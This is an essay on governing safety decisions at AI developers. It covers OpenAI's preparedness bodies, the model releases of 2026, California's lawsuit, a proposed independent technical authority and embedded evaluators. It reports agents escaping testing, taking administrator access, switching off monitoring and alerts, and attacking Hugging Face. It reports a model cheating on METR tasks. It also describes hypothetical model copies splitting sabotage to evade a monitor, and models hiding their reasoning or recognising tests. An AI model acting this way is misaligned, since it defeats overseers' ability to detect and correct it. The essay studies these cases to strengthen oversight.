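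Staff outside the group can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is very sensitive. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or "about its implementation". An evaluator who thinks her team stopped testing too soon can therefore raise a concern without showing that anyone broke a rule. However, the framework does not entitle her to a written answer or require the release to wait for one.

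### Who has led preparedness

The framework's decision-making rules do not mention the head of preparedness, whose influence comes from leading the preparedness team's work. The first version of the framework, a 2023 beta, made the team responsible for research, testing, monitoring and forecasting, and had it report regularly to the advisory group. Whoever leads that work chooses what to test and how to present the results. Don McCormack had some of the same influence in the Columbia case when he summarised the engineers' analysis for the mission managers.

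Aleksander Madry led OpenAI's preparedness team in May 2024, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI Yeni Güvenlik Takımını Duyurdu*, a Turkish news report. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over later that year. By April 2025, Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems, had the title of chief of preparedness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that the new head would lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months.

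OpenAI has had four heads of preparedness in little more than two years, whereas a director of Naval Reactors serves for eight. A head who leaves after five months may not oversee even one model from its first tests to its wider use.

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Heidecke left after the change and that Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of the month and given its work to senior staff in existing teams.

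OpenAI disputes this. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement added on 18 August to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

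In both accounts, different people lead the work on different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The statement does not name a head of preparedness, and by then Scandinaro had moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI. It is unclear whether anyone now holds the post as OpenAI advertised it.

### The case for putting risk staff inside research teams

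Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that integrating safety with model development would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in important decisions. The Next Web also says that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, and that its assessors may know less about a model than the people who built it. Bowman gave a similar reason for having no separate safety department at Naval Reactors. A researcher who has worked on a model for months will often notice that a test is too easy before an assessor who received the model last week.

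Events in August gave this argument some support. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that OpenAI had tightened its training requirements, and that Glaese said staff could not continue runs that fell short, however long the fixes took. A manager who runs both research and safety can stop a training run without persuading another department.

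Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. Naval Reactors is not a counterexample, because its director was independent of the people who wanted the ship and the law protected the post. Glaese works for the company that wants to release the AI model, and her superiors can reorganise her department whenever they like. In 2026 OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it described the changes to its preparedness work as streamlining.

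Another weakness of dividing the work by subject is that a danger can fall between two offices, as the shuttle's foam did. OpenAI describes a possible case in its framework. A model skilled at hacking and able to act alone for long periods might get around isolation and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to detect every other risk. If the cyber specialists assess the hacking and someone else assesses the autonomy, a third person has to combine their findings. In the structure OpenAI described, that person would be Jain, so an assessor should ask how much time and how many staff she has for this work.

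### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's safety committee began in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its members, so he was in effect helping to oversee his own decisions. According to OpenAI, he was still a member when Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that year.

OpenAI corrected this in September 2024 by making the body an independent board committee chaired by Kolter. According to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

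Later descriptions of this power differ. In the 2025 framework, the committee reviews decisions and demands reports, while "the Board may reverse a decision". But according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian version (2026) of a TechCrunch report, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. In a dispute, a few directors who specialise in safety could agree on a delay fairly quickly, but a vote of the full board would include people with other priorities. Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, and the Foundation holds a large stake in the company, so it too loses money when a profitable product is late.

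Under either description, the committee's power works like a veto. The framework does not require the committee to approve a release, so a decision stands unless the directors act. Under the framework, the directors get their information from OpenAI's leadership. An evaluator's warning might pass through her research lead, Jain, the advisory group and Altman before it reached Kolter. The framework gives the committee no engineers of its own to repeat a test.

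In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to this committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. He still advises the government but will not take part in its model evaluations or in any of its work that concerns OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear the commercial arguments for a release without being responsible for the company's results.

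Christiano's appointment gives the committee someone who can tell whether a test was any good. That expertise lets him ask much better questions, but as one director he still needs staff to check the answers. He has also already disagreed with the company in public. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that by joining he neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

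### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first hard test of these arrangements. In early August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that the model, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In that case, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold, but Astra may have reached it before any such update.

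Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, along with many research projects that involved Astra or cybersecurity. On 1 September, in a post called *Path to Astra*, it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, with what it described as stronger safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

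OpenAI may well have set a suitable standard during those weeks. But outsiders cannot check the release against the rule, because the old framework contains no Critical standard and the new one does not seem to be public. OpenAI says it was making its requirements stricter, unlike the shuttle managers who rewrote their debris rule. It could support that claim by publishing the standard and the date it took effect.

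The Safety and Security Committee's role in this is unclear. If it has the final say, as TechCrunch reported, it must have approved Astra or chosen not to intervene. But the explanations came from executives. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, told reporters that OpenAI had to be willing "to slow down or withhold further scaling" when it was not confident enough about safety. According to Sizov, a week after the release Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a question about his views. In 2024 the company had at least announced that the committee had reviewed the safety of its o1 model.

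On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI had withdrawn the planned release of GPT-6.1. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributed the withdrawal to internal tests in which the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in its November post that it was holding the model back to meet its safety standards.

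Withholding a finished model is expensive, so this is good evidence that somebody took the test results seriously, but it is unclear who. The committee may have blocked the release, the executives may have withdrawn it because they expected the committee to object, or they may have decided without considering the committee. The committee has real power in the first two cases, but in the third the outcome depended on the executives' judgement that month. A short published record of what the advisory group recommended, what Altman decided and whether the committee reviewed it would show which of these happened without revealing technical secrets.

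### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group, on 16 November 2026. He alleges that they broke the state's unfair competition law and created a public nuisance. His complaint accuses OpenAI of "deficient safety procedures" and of knowingly testing a dangerous product without oversight, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

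The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI itself disclosed these cases to the attorney general, and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta notes that the company reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If so, the evidence available to any of OpenAI's safety bodies could have been incomplete even if everyone in the chain had passed it on faithfully.

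OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, from CBS News, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents were escaping before the attack on Hugging Face. If staff missed the signs, or saw them and did not pass them on, the fault lay in monitoring or filtering, and a stronger veto at the top would not have helped. If the signs reached people who could have stopped the tests but let them continue, the fault lay in the authority itself. Minutes and messages from the first half of 2026 could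 show which happened, and whether the advisory group or the board's committee had heard of the earlier escapes.

The case may eventually make such records public. According to the complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI describes its cooperation more favourably.

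The fines alone would not change OpenAI's incentives much. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, though a different way of counting could make it much larger. The state is also asking for any profits from the alleged misconduct and for orders to change how OpenAI works, which could matter far more to a company of its size.

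### OpenAI and the six questions

OpenAI has most of the parts of a technical authority, but they are split among different groups. The specialists who run the tests work in the research and safety organisation. The advisory group sees their reports, but only the board's committee can stop a release, and it depends on the chief executive for its information. NASA's headquarters safety staff were in a similar position before the loss of Columbia.

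The chief executive also controls the requirements. The advisory group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, and he decides on them. He can also lower the safeguards if a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must then confirm this rigorously, conclude that its change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. The public admission is useful because it lets people who have no part in the launch see that the standard has been relaxed.

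The chief executive is also responsible for resourcing the framework, which gives neither the advisory group nor the committee a budget. The outside assessors described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* could give the committee another source of evidence if their findings reach it directly.

Kolter's committee at OpenAI has a recognised power to delay a release against the chief executive's wishes, which Anthropic's policy does not give to its Responsible Scaling Officer. But Anthropic's officer has to approve the company's risk assessment, while OpenAI's advisory group can only comment on OpenAI's. Neither company has published a case in which its safety body refused something the chief executive wanted. The table compares formal powers, so it does not show how firmly anyone uses them.

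| Question | Naval Reactors | NASA | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it decide? | The director sets the requirements and also delivers the reactors | Technical authorities control safety requirements and waivers, while programme managers run the missions | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve risk assessments and the plans that follow | The advisory group recommends and the CEO decides |
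| To whom does it answer? | The Navy and the Energy Department, with direct access to the Secretary of the Navy | Field centre directors and headquarters chiefs, then the Administrator | The policy does not specify | The CEO appoints the advisory group, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board |
| Who pays and staffs it? | It has its own engineers and two dedicated laboratories | Funds from outside the projects, with gaps, and engineers from the field centres | The RSO has no separate budget or guaranteed staff | The CEO provides the resources, and the committee has no engineers of its own |
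| Does it see the raw evidence? | The director reads engineers' own proposals and dissents, and hears from resident representatives | Authorities sit on project boards and can use NESC's independent tests | The RSO sees the full risk report and colleagues' criticism | The advisory group gets test reports and can ask for more, while the committee relies on leadership |
| Can it stop work? | Yes, including reactor start-up and unsafe work on site | Yes, by refusing a waiver or refusing to accept a risk | Apparently, because the RSO must approve, but no rule covers a disagreement | The advisory group cannot, but the committee can delay a release |
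| Who can overrule it, and who records that? | The director settles disputes after reading written dissents | Superiors up to the Administrator, who must give a dissenter a written decision | The policy names nobody and requires no record | The CEO can reject the group's advice, which OpenAI documents internally, and the full board can presumably overrule the committee |

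## Setting up such an authority in an AI company

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, adapted a scheme from banking and other industries to AI companies. In this scheme, the teams that build and sell a product manage the risks they create, separate risk specialists set rules and question those teams' work, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued that the auditors should be independent of senior managers and could also take reports from whistleblowers. He conceded that an audit team would cost money and slow work down, and that there was little empirical evidence for its benefits.

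A technical authority would do the job of Schuett's risk specialists and also have the right to refuse. Auditors would still need to check it, because an office that both sets a standard and grants exceptions to it can become lax without noticing.

### A standard and a case for meeting it

The authority first has to write requirements that a launch team can fail. For example, it might bar staff from letting a new model write code for the company's own systems until monitoring software catches at least 95 per cent of the sabotage that testers plant in the model's work. The requirement also has to specify how much testing is enough. If the software catches all 59 planted attempts in a test, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the software meets the standard, because software that caught only 95 per cent of sabotage would catch all 59 less than one time in twenty. A rule that risks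 must be "acceptable" is much harder to enforce, since anyone who wants the launch can argue that the risks are acceptable.

AI has few agreed requirements like this, and even basic measurements are in dispute. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. A company with a limit of 100 hours could have passed or failed the model by choosing how to count the cheating.

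That is a reason to decide how to count the results before the test is run, and a standard can do this. Early requirements can deal largely with evidence: which tests the launch team must run, how hard it must try to draw out a dangerous ability, and what happens if a test breaks (the safe rule is to count it as a failure). Rickover's engineers also had to write requirements for a new technology. Some of the first requirements will be wrong, and many waivers of the same requirement are a good sign that it is one of them.

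A list of requirements can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, so the launch team should also write a safety case, which breaks the claim that the model is safe into smaller claims, with evidence for each. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will examine four such claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

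If each claim had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, all four would be wrong only once in 10,000 cases. But a model that was good at hiding its intentions could make three of the claims wrong at once by passing the tests, leaving nothing suspicious in the records of internal use and concealing its reasoning. Similarly, METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less. Reviewers of a safety case should therefore ask which claims depend on each other, and whether a model that has learned to avoid detection could produce a clean result.

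Safety cases have also failed in older industries. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer.

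The authority's engineers should therefore try to find flaws in the safety case but should not write it. This also helps with Bowman's worry that a strong safety office leads everyone else to leave responsibility for safety to that office. The product lead signs a statement that the model meets the standard and that the safety case is true. The head of the authority signs a statement that the standard is good enough for this model and that she has approved any exceptions. To keep the launch team careful, the company can copy Naval Reactors and treat every fault the authority finds as a failure of the team's own testing.

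### Staff, computing time and access

The head of the authority should report to the chief executive and have the right to go to the board's safety committee without asking anyone's permission. The authority's staff should not work for the heads of research or product, who would otherwise control their pay and promotion.

Staffing the authority is difficult because the best experts want to build models. Evaluators need to recognise a worthless test, even if they couldn't build a model themselves, and people who have recently trained one are good at that. Researchers could join the authority for two years with a guaranteed job to return to, provided they never judge a model they worked on. NESC borrows specialists for much the same reason. However, a researcher returning to her old department next year may not want to annoy it, so the authority also needs permanent senior staff who make the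 final judgement.

Evaluators also compete with research and product teams for computing time. If their jobs wait in the same queue, they will run shorter tests as the launch date approaches, and short tests tend to make a model look safer than it is. The board could reserve computing time for them equal to a fixed percentage of the time used for training. One per cent of a training run that took 100 million processor-hours would be a million hours. Any percentage is a guess for now, but a budget tied to training would grow with the models.

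The authority should be able to read training logs, monitoring alerts and complete records of what the model did, stored where the company's AI agents can't alter them. No one can read all of these records, so the information gets filtered in a new way. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They rated the agents' judgement as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

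An evaluator can check some records by hand. If one record in a thousand shows the model misbehaving, she has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such record by reading 3,000 chosen at random. She would need to read 300,000 to have the same chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 100,000 records, so she has to rely on software to search for rare faults. She can still read a sample of the records the software did not flag.

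The authority also needs to talk to staff in private, because an engineer who worked on the training run often knows which test to distrust but would never put that in a report. If she disagrees with a decision, she should be able to file a formal dissent without alleging that anyone broke a rule, and get a written answer within, say, five working days.

### The power to stop work

An authority with power only over releases would have acted too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) likewise argues that testing only the finished model comes too late.

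The company should need the authority's agreement before it starts a large training run, uses a new model internally, or releases it. Between those points, the authority needs the right to halt work immediately. Engineers save the model at intervals during training, which limits the loss from a halt because they can resume from the last copy. The chief executive could overrule a refusal only personally and in writing, with a copy to the board's safety committee. Work would wait while the committee had, say, three days to step in.

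A company that stops while its rivals continue could lose income and influence over how others behave. The authority should not weigh this risk, because a competitor's actions do not affect whether the monitoring software catches 95 per cent of sabotage. The chief executive may still decide that falling behind is the greater danger. Under this design she has to record that judgement beside the list of unmet requirements, and the board can check later whether the competitor was as close as she claimed.

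An independent technical authority exposes the pressure to race but does not remove it. If three companies are equally advanced and two of them have no such authority, the third may overrule its authority every time. Only rules that bind all three would solve that. Amodei in effect proposes such rules in his five principles for a federal law, which are risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development generally.

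The published rules of two other large developers are vaguer about who decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls for a review of the safety case before the company launches a model that has reached a critical level of capability, and before some large-scale internal uses of such a model. It leaves approval to internal governance bodies and does not name a responsible person. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), a leadership team approves a model, asks for more tests or demands more safeguards. Neither framework prohibits the people who approve a model from also being responsible for its commercial success.

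### Tenure and pay

The head of the authority could serve a fixed five-year term, with her salary set in advance by the board. Only the board's committee could remove her, and only for a stated cause. Her staff also need protection. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. He does not take a position on whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were, colleagues may now share less with outsiders than the rules allow, for fear of being fired. A company could reduce that fear by having the committee review any dismissal of someone who works on safety assessments.

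Shares are harder to deal with because they make up much of what AI companies pay their staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. There seems to be no good reason to exempt the person inside the company who approves the same risk assessment. The authority's senior staff could sell their shares when they join and be paid in cash instead.

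Some good candidates would refuse to sell their shares, which might be worth far more in a few years. The company can offer more cash, which would cost it little for a few dozen people, but it can't fully match that potential gain. The candidates who accept would be those who care less about the share price, which is a reasonable way to select them. Selling shares is only a partial solution, because it doesn't remove the influence of friendship or loyalty to the company's mission.

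### A release decision

Suppose a company wants to release a model called Heron on 1 March. Heron can work on software for days, and a large customer has already signed up. To test the monitoring software, the product team plants 60 acts of sabotage, and the software catches 58. The team reports this on a slide as 97 per cent, against a standard of 95.

The authority's statistician objects after checking the underlying counts. Software that catches only 95 per cent would do at least this well in about 42 of every 100 such tests, so the result is far too weak to show that Heron's monitor meets the standard. The slide omits this uncertainty, although nobody has lied.

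The authority's own evaluators then run 200 sabotage attempts, written by people who have never seen how the monitor works. In 80 of them, several copies of Heron divide the sabotage between them so that no single copy does anything alarming. The monitor misses 18 of these, but only one of the 120 attempts by a single copy.

The product lead asks for a waiver to release Heron to customers, who would run only one copy at a time. He chose the single-copy group after seeing that its results were favourable, so the evaluators run another 100 single-copy attempts, and the monitor catches them all. The authority grants the waiver for 60 days, with a block on running several copies together, and the release goes ahead on 1 March.

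Meanwhile, the head of research wants to use hundreds of copies of Heron inside the company. The authority refuses, and he appeals to the chief executive, pointing out that a rival is expected to launch a similar model in three weeks. To overrule the refusal, she would have to state in writing that she is letting Heron work on the company's own systems under a monitor that misses a fifth of this kind of sabotage. She decides to wait. Engineers repair the monitor in eleven days, and it then catches 294 of 300 new attempts by groups of copies. A monitor that only just met the 95 per cent limit would do that well less than one time in a hundred.

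One evaluator still dissents because she suspects that Heron recognised the tests and behaved better than it would in real work. The chief executive and the committee receive her objection in her own words. They approve internal use but order weekly hand checks of real records for the first two months, and they explain the decision to her.

This example is an easy case for the design because the fault could be repaired and the chief executive was willing to wait. A more determined chief executive would have overruled the authority. The outcome would then have depended on the committee, which would have had the figures and three days to act.

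### What outsiders can add

The company would still pay everyone in such an authority. Outside evaluators can check whether the authority has become too lenient, compare companies, and publish what they find, though until recently they had little power to do so. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but METR's agreement for Sol gave the company the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions but warned the public not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

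On 12 September 2026 Amodei went further, promising that embedded evaluators would work permanently inside Anthropic, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic gave a team from METR internal access in October. METR's staff already knew the company well from reviewing several of its risk reports. For one review they received internal documents and interviewed key employees, and for another they saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms below come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety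 Push*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the Apollo announcement that Mowshowitz quotes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, under a promise of permanent access | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
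| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on models that only OpenAI's staff use |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. ITPro reports that the fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

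### Criticism of the two programmes

Critics of OpenAI focus on Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

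OpenAI responds that nobody has yet established standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assessments, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for "key, relevant and timely safety claims". Transluce also plans a broader assessment in early 2027. These are fair points about a pilot, but they do not explain why Altman promised more in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company decides what the investigators see.

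Anthropic's terms are better, though it also chose its own evaluators. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies had earlier sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Anthropic now plans three levels of access. METR has the highest level. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, has the lowest and needs approval to publish.

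The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

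The small number of evaluators is another weakness. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responds that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He still thinks six are better than none. The number probably matters less if METR can choose what to examine, because the company can't predict which records METR will read.

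### Whether restricted access filters warnings again

Apollo's agreement shows how a warning could weaken on its way out of the company. If an OpenAI engineer wants to tell an assessor that a monitor was switched off for part of a training run, OpenAI must first approve her for the conversation or join it. Apollo then can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Finally, OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from the report. Each step has a legitimate purpose, since staff can be mistaken and trade secrets are valuable, but together they resemble the layers of managers in the Columbia case. The engineer may also say less if her employer will know that she spoke.

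The agreement has a safeguard that NASA's managers lacked. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. Readers will know that information is missing, but not what it is. This is more useful to a regulator who can demand it than to a member of the public.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is more worrying, because OpenAI's worst known failure began in internal testing. But Transluce's complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because it gives the directors an account that no executive has shortened. A company that wants to protect its secrets could copy this arrangement, with one report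 for the public and a complete one for the people who can stop the work.

None of these evaluators can halt work themselves. If METR found that Anthropic's monitoring had failed, it could tell the company and later the public, but someone inside the company would have to stop the work. Embedded evaluators can therefore check a technical authority and give it evidence, but they can't replace it.

### The White House Accord and state laws

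On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic says the audit pledge commits companies to working with independent external "auditors or evaluators". A company could therefore satisfy the pledge with either an auditor, who checks whether the company did what its rules require, or an evaluator, who judges how dangerous a model is. OpenAI, as quoted by ITPro, describes its own commitment as independent assessment of its "safety controls" and counts the November pilots towards it.

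The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A safety officer can still cite it when an executive wants to cancel an audit, and she could appeal to the board committee it calls for. Whether that committee can stop work depends on the company.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and describe how they use outside assessors. It does not require an audit, because legislators removed a provision in an earlier draft that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

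California's law also protects whistleblowers. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report. The law protects employees from retaliation if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents and they reasonably believe that there is a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. It may not cover an engineer on another team who notices a fault in a test, or an evaluator who only thinks the testing stopped too soon. A company setting up a technical authority can protect both in its own policy by covering anyone who files a formal dissent in good faith.
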